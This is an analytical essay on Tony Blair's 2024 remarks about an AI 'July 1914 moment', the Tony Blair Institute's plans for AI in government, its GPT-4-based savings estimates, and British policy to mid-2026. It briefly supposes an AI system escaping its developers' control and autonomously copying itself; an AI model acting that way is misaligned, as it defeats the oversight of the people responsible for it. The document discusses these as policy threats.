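# Tony Blair, "AI's 1914 moment" and how governments should prepare for AI

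## The June 2024 interview: Patel's question about July 1914 and Blair's answer

Tony Blair was prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007. In 2016 he founded the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a not-for-profit organisation that publishes policy papers and sends teams to work with presidents and prime ministers, in about 40 countries by mid-2024. The institute says on its *About us* page that it grew out of Blair's belief that a country's success depends on how well its leaders lead and govern. Blair now tells those leaders that artificial intelligence is the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, and that most of them have not come to terms with it.

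Blair put this most bluntly to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists, technologists and historians. Triggernometry (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patel*, introduced him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". Patel published the interview, *Tony Blair*, on 26 June 2024, eight days before a general election that Blair expected his Labour Party to win. Patel asked how governments would deal with "a huge July 1914-type moment, but for AI". Blair replied that they would not know where to begin, but did not discuss the history. The comparison with 1914 was Patel's, and he also used it in the episode's full title.

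### What July 1914 implies

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. For more than three weeks little happened in public. Then, on the evening of 23 July, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply, and twelve days later the great powers of Europe were at war. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, describes many people acting on bad information. Vienna had timed its ultimatum for when the French president put to sea, and he did not land until 29 July. Berlin thought Britain might stay neutral, while the British cabinet could not agree on what it would do. Russia began preparing to mobilise before Austria-Hungary had declared war. Applied to AI, the comparison implies a sudden crisis in which rival powers react to each other's moves and unprepared leaders must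 make grave decisions within days, using poor information.

Historians dispute how unprepared the leaders of 1914 were. Otte (2014), in *July Crisis*, stresses their failings and miscalculations, which suits Patel's use of the episode. Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, holds that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately. Mombauer also finds deliberation, though not equally everywhere: Vienna wrote its ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse it, and Berlin promised support even if a European war followed. German generals expected Russia to become too strong to beat within a few years and preferred to fight early. On this reading, better briefings alone would not have kept the peace, because two of the governments did not put peace first. Similarly, after an AI accident, ministers might understand the technology well and still face a rival who saw the accident as an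 opportunity, or who feared that the ministers saw it as one.

### The question and the answer

Patel said that people in the AI industry found such a crisis plausible, "though potentially unlikely", within the next few years. His examples were an AI that had escaped its developers' control and a bioweapon made with AI's help. He asked whether governments would have the technical competence to respond, and whether the news would immediately set off a race between the West and China.

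Blair replied, "Right now, definitely not," which can only have been an answer about competence. He accepted that a crisis of this kind might come, and said that if it came now, political leaders "wouldn't know where to begin in solving that problem". He blamed a lack of contact between what he called the change makers and the policy makers. In his account, policy makers fear the people who build the technology, and the builders see policy makers as an obstruction, so the two groups hardly talk. Blair said he had come to Silicon Valley partly to bring them together. He said he was also constantly telling Labour that a new government could not treat the technology as an afterthought. His assessment is testimony rather than measurement, and his organisation offers the help he says leaders need. But he spoke regularly with dozens of heads of government, and few people can have been better placed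 to judge how much they knew.

Blair said nothing at this point about a race with China. He told Patel to "leave aside all the geopolitics," including America and China, and went on to discuss how AI would change the economy and daily life. He also did not propose an emergency plan, a legal power to make a company shut down or hand over a dangerous system, or a channel through which Western governments could tell Beijing what had happened. Patel returned to the subject a few minutes later, asking what Blair would do as prime minister beyond announcing a task force, and whether he would dismiss the responsible officials and set up a new department. Blair distinguished between types of expertise but did not name any measure he would take.

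China came up again near the end, in a discussion of the 1990s. Blair said that China had a right to great influence and that he did not believe in trying to constrain or contain it. But because its system was partly hostile to the West's, he said, the West had to "retain military and technological superiority" while leaving room for cooperation. He took the same position a year later in Tianjin, arguing in the World Economic Forum's *A Conversation with Sir Tony Blair* (2025) for being strong enough to deal with whatever China did and for staying engaged with it. This is conventional and sensible enough as a general policy towards a rival, but it does not cover what to do in the week after an AI system escapes, and 1914 suggests why that matters. Germany's military leaders pressed for war because they believed a rival was about to pull ahead for good. A government that hears its competitor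 promise lasting technological superiority may reason in the same way. Dialogue in quiet times would need to include an agreed way to share facts in an emergency.

### COVID, and who decides

Patel had been comparing AI with the pandemic for some weeks. At a conference at the start of June he gave a talk that Manifold Markets posted as *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (2024). In the Blair interview he used COVID-19 as a test of how states behave under pressure. He was alarmed that so many governments had made the same mistakes with testing and vaccine distribution. He thought a pandemic was technically the simpler problem, since the world had made and distributed vaccines before. He asked whether people should hope that the private sector would deal with AI instead if governments could not manage a pandemic.

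Blair was kinder to the governments. He said the disease was plainly worse than ordinary flu but not the bubonic plague, so it was hard to know how much of a country to close. Leaders had to weigh medical advice against the economy and public anxiety, and they "weren't sure where to go for advice". He thought there was a case that lockdowns had done more harm than good in the developing world. None of this explains why different countries made such similar errors, which was what Patel had asked.

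Blair's lesson from the pandemic was that specialists should advise and elected politicians should decide. Scientists say how a disease will probably spread, companies say what vaccines they can make, and regulators say how far they can shorten the trials. The decision to lock down could not be left to the specialists, he said, "because that's not their expertise". (UnHerd (2024) reversed the meaning of this remark by inserting "politicians" as the people who could not be trusted with the choice.) In an AI crisis, governments would depend on the developers to explain what was happening and what the options were, and ministers would pick one and take the blame. "When you decide, you divide," he said, a line he repeated that September when promoting his book *On Leadership* (Michigan Public, 2024).

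The principle is sound as far as democratic responsibility goes. Britain had roughly this arrangement during the pandemic in 2020. The month after the interview, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* (2024) found that ministers, often without training in emergencies, had received too narrow a range of scientific advice and had often failed to challenge it, and that groupthink had weakened the advice itself. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025) found that the government's scientific advisers had worked well and extremely fast, but that ministers had not clearly told them their aims. Politicians therefore need enough knowledge to question the experts, and experts need to know what the politicians want to achieve. The second report also found that better planning would have changed the choices available to ministers. The inquiry thought they had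 no acceptable alternative left by 23 March 2020, when lockdown began, and it cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July.

Blair also said that the countries that gave vaccine production to private companies and told them to "run with it" had done best. That leaves out much of what the state did. In Britain, companies could move quickly because the state took on the financial risk and set aside its own procedures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (2026) credits Britain's vaccine success to companies, universities and government. It lists a temporary Vaccine Taskforce among the causes, along with the government's willingness to pay for development before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Boris Johnson's former chief adviser told Patel in an earlier interview, *Dominic Cummings*, that officials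 could not buy anything quickly under the normal rules, so the prime minister told the new taskforce to ignore them.

A greater weakness in the comparison is that vaccine makers had not caused the pandemic, whereas in Patel's first example the developer has caused the crisis. A company whose model had escaped would be the main source of facts about its own failure. It would have reasons to play down the danger, such as lawsuits and its share price, and it might be slow to suggest switching off its main product. Even an honest company might not understand what its system was doing. Blair said that in such a crisis "you would absolutely depend on the people who were developing AI", but he did not say how a government would check what they told it.

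Blair had two possible answers available. He did not mention the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain founded in November 2023 to test the most capable models itself. He did mention the intelligence services, which he said were "all over this stuff now", but the faulty intelligence on Iraq during his own time in office is a well-known warning about relying on them. When Patel cited Iraq and asked how a leader could tell good intelligence from bad, Blair said that in hindsight "you've got to go much deeper" and must not treat a regime's past conduct as evidence of what it is doing now. That advice on questioning specialists would help a minister dealing with an AI company more than his division of labour does.

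Blair is also not neutral on how far governments should rely on technology companies. In *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported that the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. The institute says it does not advocate for Oracle or any other supplier.

### Inertia and distraction

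Blair's answer about AI rests on a general theory of why governments fail, and he spent more of the interview on that theory than on any crisis. He said politics may be the only occupation that puts people with no experience into a job of immense power. He had never been a minister before he became prime minister. In his view, leaders have to be persuaders to win an election but chief executives to govern, and many never make the change. He dated his own change to the second half of his ten years in office, when he began to reform health care, education and criminal justice. If leaders normally take that long to learn, one who is new to office may not be ready for an AI crisis in the next few years.

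The new leader then meets a permanent civil service. Blair said that officials conspire, if at all, "for inertia", and rejected the idea of a "deep state" working against elected governments. In his account, officials assume that politicians come and go, and that the country will do well enough if the civil service can keep managing it as it is. Leaders make this easy for officials by confusing ambitions with policies. When Blair asks a president for his policies, he often gets a list of good intentions that nobody has worked out how to achieve.

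His remedy is a set of four Ps, which he says hold for the United States and for a small African country alike:

- Prioritise, because a government that tries to do everything will do nothing.
- Find the right policy, often with help from outside government.
- Put the right personnel in the posts that matter most.
- Manage performance, which means following a decision through until it has taken effect.

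Leaders find it hard to keep to their priorities. The institute sometimes compares a leader's diary with his stated priorities, and Blair said these can get just 4 per cent of the leader's time. Patel asked whether a head of government wastes 80 or 90 per cent of the working day. Blair thought that too high, but said the wasted share was "a lot" and more than it used to be.

Cummings, who shares little of Blair's politics, gave Patel much the same account of working in Downing Street. He called the prime minister's time the most important asset in the system, and said that most of it went to the news and the media. He also said, as Blair did not, that in an emergency the decisions departments cannot make quickly all go to the prime minister's office. In March 2020, officials told him that protective equipment for hospitals would arrive from China in the summer, months after the peak, because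 that was how long shipping took. Only the prime minister could order them to send aircraft instead. In an AI crisis, urgent decisions would presumably go to the same office, and a leader who had never thought about AI would face them all at once.

The four Ps are a method for carrying out a programme over several years, so they do not quite fit Patel's question. Blair listed crises, along with events and scandals, as part of a "conspiracy of distraction" that keeps leaders from their priorities, but in a July 1914 moment the crisis would have to be the priority. The method can help only if a government has already used it to make preparing for an AI emergency one of its few priorities, with a policy, capable people and regular checks. Blair did not say this himself, but it is a reasonable extension of his thinking. He also told Patel that in policy "there is a right answer", and that leaders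 should find it first and work out the politics afterwards. By contrast, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, wrote of decisions under extreme pressure that there was "often no right answer or good outcome" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

Blair's model of a leader who overcame inertia is Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore, whom he first visited in the 1990s as leader of the opposition. Lee asked why he had come, since Labour had always hated him. Blair credits Singapore's rise to three decisions that seem obvious now but were bitterly contested at the time. Lee made English the common language, though many wanted a local one. He brought in the best managers and thinkers from anywhere in the world, including Britain, the former colonial power. He also refused to tolerate corruption, and paid ministers so well that they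 had less reason to take bribes.

Patel asked what the three equivalents of Lee's decisions would be for a Western government, and whether old states could still make such a fresh start. Blair said "you definitely can," but instead of three decisions he offered one large task, using AI to change health care, education and government. By Blair's own test, this reply is closer to an ambition than a policy, because each of Lee's choices was specific enough for an official to know whether he was obeying it.

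### Does governance decide a country's fate?

Blair's confidence in leaders rests on his claim to Patel that the quality of governance "is the determinant" of whether a country succeeds, now that capital and technology can move anywhere. He supported it with pairs of neighbours that had started out alike. In the early 1990s, people thought Ukraine's prospects were as good as Poland's, but Poland then did far better. Rwanda suffered a genocide and is now, he said, among the most respected countries in Africa, unlike neighbouring Burundi. He called the Korean peninsula the "biggest experiment in human governance" ever, and noted that in the 1960s South Korea was no richer per head than Sierra Leone.

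The country comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Blair spoke of Poland and Ukraine both coming out of the Soviet Union, but Poland was never part of it and kept its own state and army under communist rule. He also says Poland succeeded because joining the European Union forced it to reform, which credits the EU at least as much as Polish leaders. The institute has worked in Rwanda for more than 15 years, according to Geoghegan and Bulman, so he is partly judging a client. The two Koreas are the strongest case because they shared a language and a history until 1945. But their whole political and economic systems differ, as do their allies, so comparing them cannot show what a better or worse leader achieves within one system. Blair also chose every pair already knowing how it had turned out.

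Patel raised two objections. He said that other things obviously differed between these countries. He also said that the United States and Britain have had good and bad leaders without the quality of their government changing much, which suggests that it depends mostly on institutions. Blair agreed that institutions matter, but answered that "good leaders should be able to build good institutions". He pointed to Lee, and to Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after Mao's death. These are fair examples of one person's decision changing a country. As a general rule, however, Blair's claim is almost impossible to refute, because any good institution can be counted as proof that a good leader built it.

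The disagreement matters for an AI crisis because Deng and Lee had decades, while a prime minister with only days to act would have to work with the institutions that already existed. That makes it important to examine whether a government has built state capacity, the ability to decide well and carry out its decisions, before the crisis. Patel also asked whether an organisation advising dozens of governments might make them too alike and leave less room for experiment. Blair replied that the institute teaches only what is true everywhere. But Patel had opened the discussion of COVID by describing governments that failed in the same way at the same time, and shared advice could cause that again if it were wrong about AI.

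### The reimagined state

The institute's programme for building state capacity is called the reimagined state. Blair introduced it when Patel asked whether health and education should go private, given how much more information technology had done for business than for public services. He said no, because voters would not let "these tech giants" run everything and would still hold the government responsible for the public interest. He said the state did little in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, then grew from the late nineteenth until people expected it to do a great deal. In his view, AI now allows a third, "much more strategic" form, in which government sets the framework and lets more varied and competing providers work within it. He and the former Conservative leader William Hague had already called for a "strategic state", as Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William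 Hague call for a remade strategic state* reported.

Blair said the main obstacle was that a public service that stops innovating carries on and gets worse, whereas a company would go out of business. He called finding a substitute for that pressure "the really tough intellectual task". His examples of AI in public services were an AI tutor that teaches each child at the child's own pace, an AI doctor, and software that writes up a doctor's notes.

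All of these concern ordinary public services in normal times. That year, the Tony Blair Institute's *Future of Britain* page described the idea as "More, better, cheaper, faster." On its current page, *The Reimagined State*, the institute promises speed and adaptability, with examples from health care, schools, policing and local councils. Neither page mentions AI emergencies. The best argument for connecting the programme to Patel's question is that a government with modern data systems and officials who used AI every day would probably cope better with a July 1914 moment. Blair did not make that argument in June. At the institute's conference on 9 July, five days after Labour won the election, he argued that AI would bring growth, savings and better public services (Tony Blair Institute, *AI means there has never been a better time to govern*, 2024).

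## The institute's plan for AI in government, 2023 to July 2024

A year before Patel asked about July 1914, Blair had endorsed a fuller answer than the one he gave Patel. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) warned that AI could be the most substantial policy challenge governments had ever faced, and that the state's existing "approaches and channels are poorly configured" to meet it. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues wrote the text, and Blair and Hague signed the foreword.

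Their evidence was that official advisory bodies had overlooked both large language models and the design behind them until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The latest AI strategies from the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, contained little or nothing about such models. The people who understood the models worked mostly for private companies, and a government needs to understand the technology to regulate it.

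### A laboratory called Sentinel

The main safety proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its scientists would look for ways to test, interpret and contain the most capable models. They would also work out how to regulate these models as they went along, because the authors thought AI regulation was still a research problem. They would tell ministers whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown. Companies might at first let Sentinel examine their models voluntarily, and later be required to by law if enough countries agreed. The authors wanted Sentinel to become the core of an international regulator, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, within five years. They thought it was worth funding only if it had enough money to matter internationally, and for scale they cited the budget of DeepMind,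 Google's London AI laboratory, at about £1 billion a year.

The AI Safety Institute, which the government founded that November, resembled Sentinel in that the state hired its own specialists to test frontier AI. It was more modest, with no regulatory role, and it depended on companies agreeing to give it access. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had launched in April 2023, two months before Blair and Hague's paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that they inspired it. They welcomed the taskforce, and asked that its head report directly to the prime minister and that its funding be raised above £100 million.

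Other recommendations came closer to Patel's two examples, the escaped AI and the bioweapon. The 2023 paper had already listed autonomously self-copying AI and the use of AI to create biological weapons as things governments might ban internationally. It also proposed that laboratories report their largest training runs. It recommended wargames for senior civil servants, special advisers and junior ministers, and scenario exercises in every department. It also recommended copying Finland's National Defence Courses, starting with a course about AI. In the Finnish courses, leaders from government, business and charities spend a month together and practise handling a crisis.

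The list of players in the wargames did not include the prime minister or the cabinet, who would have to make the hardest decisions. Even so, a minister who had spent a few days practising a response to an escaped AI model would have some idea where to begin if one did escape. Blair did not mention any of this to Patel.

### An assistant, co-workers and a policy twin

By 2024 the Tony Blair Institute was writing much more about the uses of AI than about its dangers. Its *Governing in the Age of AI* appeared on 20 May 2024, five weeks before the Patel interview. The institute wrote it with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients including the National Health Service (NHS), and Faculty's chief executive signed the foreword with Blair. Faculty had a commercial interest in the conclusions, because the plan called for thousands of software tools, most of them built with help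 from private AI firms. Some of the evidence that such tools work also came from Faculty.

The report said British public services were caught in a "doom loop". Labour-intensive services cost more each year, so governments hold down pay and delay investment. Good staff leave, backlogs grow, and the pressure drives out more staff. The institute thought AI could break the loop and set out three systems that could be running by 2030.

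Each citizen would have a digital public assistant. It would use data that departments already held to work out which benefits and services the person was entitled to, and offer them without requiring a form. People could ask it questions in plain language, correct their records and opt out of automated decisions, and a named official would be responsible for every decision. Portugal already did something similar on a small scale, using government and energy-company data to enrol eligible households automatically in a cheaper tariff.

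Officials would work alongside AI "co-workers" on a shared platform. A system would have to earn its autonomy on each new kind of task, in three stages:

- As a *shadow*, it reaches its own decision on each case and explains it, while an official decides the same case and corrects the system where it is wrong.
- As a *helper*, it proposes the decision, and an official reads a summary and either approves it or sends it for review.
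- As a *co-worker*, it decides most cases alone, and officials check a random 10 per cent.

This is a sensible way to introduce software that makes mistakes, but officials at the shadow stage may look at the system's suggestion before deciding, which makes them a weaker check on it. The institute left the pass mark for promotion to be settled later and did not say what error rate would get a system demoted. Random checks are also poor at catching rare errors. If a co-worker wrongly refused 100 benefit claims out of 100,000, officials would see about ten of them. A good record on ordinary cases also shows little about how a system will behave in a week of unusual ones.

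Ministers and senior officials would use the National Policy Twin, which would combine departmental data, official statistics, regulations and digital models of infrastructure. They could use it to compare hundreds or thousands of policy options, whereas officials now compare four or five. All departments, including the Treasury, would work from the same underlying data.

The institute wanted an AI Mission Control in Downing Street to build all this, led by a chief executive who would report to the prime minister. There was a good case for putting one body in charge. The National Audit Office had found two months earlier, in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), that the government's draft plan for AI in the public sector did not name a department with overall responsibility. Only 21 per cent of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey had an AI strategy.

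Mission Control was the first item in a plan for the new government's first 100 days. The others were to:

- put the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of departmental spending, in charge of digital transformation;
- ask the National Audit Office to tolerate a certain rate of failed projects;
- recruit AI specialists at no less than 75 per cent of market pay;
- choose a few departments as models for the rest;
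- require every government digital service to offer a documented way of reaching its data, a rule the institute called a "Bezos mandate" after the founder of Amazon.

### What the plan offers in an emergency

The report covers emergencies only briefly, mainly at the end of its account of the Policy Twin. The institute wrote that officials could use the Twin to track threats to energy or supply chains, and to keep contingency plans up to date and carry them out quickly, which many governments had struggled to do when COVID arrived. It also cited a system that Faculty had built for the NHS during the pandemic, which gave crisis managers daily figures for current and forecast bed demand in all 215 trusts.

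That is a real achievement, and a good precedent for any crisis that shows up in the government's own data. An escaped AI model might not show up there, because the important facts would be on the developer's computers, and the Twin could simulate very little until the company shared them. Giving the whole government one "source of truth" also carries a risk, because somebody needs to question the assumptions behind it. The institute looked forward to "eradicating tedious debates over assumptions", but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received on preparing for emergencies in the years before the pandemic.

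The plan might even create a new weakness, because departments would build hundreds or thousands of tools on commercial models, running largely on rented computers. (The institute suggested seeking good rates from Oracle, whose founder is one of its major donors, and from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and letting departments choose.) If ministers had to order a developer to switch off a model at short notice, some of their own services might stop too. The institute did propose a separate government model for national security work, CrownIntel, at about £70 million over five years, which would limit the damage where it mattered most.

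Mission Control would have helped most with Patel's problem, because a prime minister facing an AI crisis would have had technical staff in the building. But the missions the institute gave as examples were safe levels of hospital bed occupancy and a 90 per cent cut in backlogs. Its plan used the AI Safety Institute only to help with a scheme for buying AI tools, gave nobody the job of preparing for an AI emergency, and no longer included the wargames and readiness courses of 2023.

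### Where the £40 billion comes from

The institute promoted the plan with a press release titled *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024). The projected saving equals £40 billion a year.

The institute based its estimate on an internal Cabinet Office estimate, reported by the National Audit Office, that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks. The public sector outside local government spent £176.2 billion on staff in 2022–23, and the institute took roughly a third of this, £58 billion, as the yearly gain once AI was fully in use. It phased the gain in between 2025 and 2029, adjusted for inflation, and reached a total of £199.7 billion. For costs, it used the top of its own range, which it gave as £9.2 billion in total. This included up to £4.4 billion for linking data, building tools and paying specialists, and about £4.7 billion for computing power.

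The institute mistakenly presented £40 billion as the annual gain "after accounting for upfront and ongoing costs". The gain before costs was £199.7 billion over five years, which is already about £40 billion a year. Subtracting the £9.2 billion in costs leaves £190.5 billion, or about £38 billion a year.

The error of £2 billion a year matters less than the weakness of the starting figure. The Cabinet Office's figure covered civil service tasks that it had classed as routine, and its officials had not examined whether automating them was feasible or what it would cost. The institute applied the same fraction to the pay of nurses and soldiers, although fewer than one in ten public employees are civil servants. It also interpreted the figure inconsistently, writing in different chapters that AI could improve a third of public-sector tasks, replace a third of *routine* tasks, and automate a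 third of all tasks.

The timetable was also very optimistic. The institute seems to have assumed that AI would be doing about a third of the work within five years, because a steady rise from a fifth of the full effect in 2025 to all of it in 2029 would produce £174 billion before inflation. The National Audit Office found that only 37 per cent of the bodies it surveyed in autumn 2023 had deployed any AI, typically for one or two purposes.

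### GPT-4 as the judge

Seven weeks later, on the day of its conference, the Tony Blair Institute published a more careful estimate in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024). This time it went through the work task by task, using O*NET, an American database that breaks nearly 1,000 occupations into 19,281 tasks. It then matched the results to British workers with the Labour Force Survey.

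The institute thought it impractical to have experts judge so many tasks, so it gave them to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 first classified each task on several features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers then gave the task back to GPT-4 with a provisional verdict based on those features. Finally, they asked it what kind of AI tool would suit the task, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost.

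The institute concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save about a fifth of all working time. It left about 2.3 million people in understaffed professions, including doctors, nurses, care workers and teachers of certain subjects, out of its estimate of the financial savings because it expected them to use the time to do less unpaid overtime and give better service. Without them, the time saved fell to a sixth, worth £41 billion a year out of a wage bill of £240 billion, or £37 billion after running costs.

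To collect that money, a government would have to cut about 1.15 million jobs over two decades, according to the institute's figure as reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024). The institute said ministers could choose instead to keep the money in public services, where savings of 1 per cent of national income would pay for a third more NHS staff.

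The new long-run figure was close to May's £40 billion, which may be why few people noticed how much the institute had changed its mind about the next five years.

| | May 2024 report | July 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill used | £176.2bn (without local government) | £240bn |
| Share of work saved | About a third | About a sixth |
| Yearly value when complete, before costs | £58bn | £41bn |
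| Costs over the first five years | £9.2bn | About £20bn |
| Net gain over the first five years | £190.5bn | £15bn |

One calculation values all the time saved and the other only savings on wages, so they are not exactly comparable. But a government that had based its first budgets on the May figure would have expected more than twelve times what the institute forecast in July. The July paper is more believable because it includes redundancy payments and training, and allows two parliaments for the work instead of one.

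Most of the criticism was about GPT-4. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the news site 404 Media that the institute might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) quoted her objection to questioning the model in stages: "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis". On this view, GPT-4 produces plausible text about tasks, and further questions just produce more such text.

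The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It had written rules for judging tasks, refined them on about 200 tasks by comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and published studies, and then applied them to the rest. It said it had "trained" a version of ChatGPT, but it meant that it had put the rules in the prompt, which does not change the model. The full paper also compared the results with an experiment on consultants' work. Its estimated savings for two similar occupations, 24.7 and 19.5 per cent, were very close to the experiment's findings. Blair told the conference that figures like these could not be precise.

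Bender was right that a language model's opinion is not an observation, but the checks provide some evidence, though not much. Two hundred tasks are about 1 per cent of the database, and a match on consultants is little help in judging the results for prison officers. The method had a precedent in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which combined GPT-4's ratings with human ones to study American jobs, but the institute left out the human raters.

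Card, in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, doubted that human experts could have judged the tasks much better, because a one-line database entry gives so little detail about the work. One O*NET task is compiling and analysing data on drainage and the location of structures for landscaping plans. Some form of AI probably helps with that already, and better AI would change the task itself, so it is hard to say what "AI can do it" means. Card also noted that the institute had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the exercise. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) added that American job descriptions are a poor fit for the NHS, which has a complicated structure of trusts and administrative layers.

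### Exposure is not a saving

A British study the following year used work diaries instead of the American job descriptions. For *Mapping the Potential*, Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute took diaries in which public-sector workers had recorded what they did over 24 hours in February 2024. The researchers scored each of 91 activities from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could help with it, then weighted the scores by the time people spent. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, reports an average of 41 per cent. Education scored 49 per cent and health care 33 per cent, because so much health care happens face to face.

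The institute's 40 per cent and the Turing researchers' 41 per cent measure different things, so the second figure does not confirm the first. The institute counted tasks, while the Turing researchers weighted hours, and the institute's own estimate of hours saved was only half as large. The diaries are better evidence of how British public servants spend their day, but the two studies are not fully independent. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains that the Turing researchers adapted their scoring rules from Eloundou and colleagues, whose work the institute had also drawn on.

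The Turing researchers measured exposure, the extent to which AI could help with a piece of work, rather than how much time it would save. They did not estimate costs or savings. Another index, in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), counts an activity as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least a quarter. If 41 per cent of an official's week met that threshold, and AI saved exactly a quarter of the time on each activity, the official would gain about 10 per cent of the week, or less than four hours, minus the time spent checking the results. That time would come a few minutes at a time. Officials may use it for other useful work, but a finance ministry could not easily turn it into budget savings. AI has improved enormously since these studies, so exposure is probably higher today, but better models alone do not reorganise offices or link their databases.

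Researchers have to watch people work to measure a saving. In *AI and the future of work*, the AI Security Institute describes a pilot that does this in a controlled setting, where human participants do tasks based on the same O*NET database.

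## What Britain did with the advice, July 2024 to July 2026

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's Labour government followed half of the institute's advice on who should run AI in government. It merged the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for departments. But according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), it moved them from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute had wanted its AI Mission Control in Downing Street.

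The location matters because a science department that builds a tool cannot make the health department use it. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, points out that the Government Digital Service did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office helped it overrule reluctant departments.

### The AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026, abolished DSIT the same week, and set up a body much closer to Mission Control. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce on 24 July, based in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The taskforce would direct the government's AI strategy and lead AI adoption across the public sector. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. He was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic.

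It is less clear who is in charge below him. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce, which also reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. Most of the engineers went elsewhere when the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI moved to the culture department, which Ball calls "a minnow of a department". The business department took on AI adoption and preparedness. Ball worries that Burnham has divided AI policy so widely that nobody can take charge of it. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

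Burnham also moved the AI Security Institute into the prime minister's office, which may be the most useful change of the two years for Patel's question. In a July 1914 moment, the specialists who test frontier models would already work for the office that had to decide. However, the taskforce's published remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and does not include preparing for an AI emergency. The government cited an emergency body, the Vaccine Taskforce, as its model, but only to show how quickly a small unit can work when it answers to the prime minister.

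### Computing power and data

The Starmer government's main statement on AI was the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the government's request, and ministers said they would act on all 50 of its recommendations. These included expanding public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, creating "AI growth zones" where developers could build data centres more quickly, and setting up a National Data Library to open public data to researchers and companies.

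In 2023, Blair and Hague asked for more computing capacity and better public data, so the plan matches their advice. Ministers followed that advice unevenly. In August 2024 they shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh that the previous government had promised. Five months later they accepted the twentyfold target, and in June 2025 they revived the Edinburgh project.

Data was the harder problem, because the institute's digital assistant and National Policy Twin both needed departments to link their records. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) showed that departments were far from able to do this. In its survey, 70 per cent of public-sector leaders said their organisation's data was poorly coordinated. The reviewers estimated that 28 per cent of central government's systems were outdated. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government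 spending, reported that 21 of the 72 highest-risk old systems still had no funding for repairs.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was also critical in June 2026. It found that the government had a vision of a digital state but no clear plan for achieving it, and that its "roadmap" lacked overall measures of progress. It also found that ministers' figures on digital spending, about £26 billion a year, were not good enough for them to make informed decisions about it. The institute's 2024 plan had allowed a few years and up to £4.4 billion for linked data, together with the tools and the specialists. That looks too optimistic, given that the government cannot fully account for its existing digital spending.

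### Digital identity, adopted and cancelled

Blair has wanted a national identity scheme for more than twenty years. His government's identity cards were abolished in 2011 (SC Media, *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme*, 2026), not long after he left office. He and Hague proposed a digital version in 2023. Starmer announced one in September 2025, chiefly to stop people working illegally, and nearly three million people signed a petition against it. Ministers then gave up on making it compulsory. On 10 June 2026 they were still bringing in business and charity leaders to help build it.

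On 18 July, two days before Burnham took office, his spokesperson announced that Burnham would drop the digital ID scheme. The spokesperson said the time and money would go "where it's most needed", such as on the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work.

It was doubtful that cancelling the £1.8 billion digital ID programme would free up any money. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *New PM cuts tax on household electricity bills to give breathing space* (2026), the cancellation would pay for removing VAT from household electricity, at a cost of about £850 million in the first year. But ministers had planned to fund the programme over three years by making cuts elsewhere. Koopman and Armstrong (2026), in *Unfunded Digital ID will not free up new cash*, quote the Office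 for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, as saying in November 2025 that "no specific funding has been identified" for it. Because the programme had no budget, the government would still have to find savings elsewhere to pay for the tax cut. Even if the programme had been funded, its cost of about £600 million a year would not have covered the tax cut.

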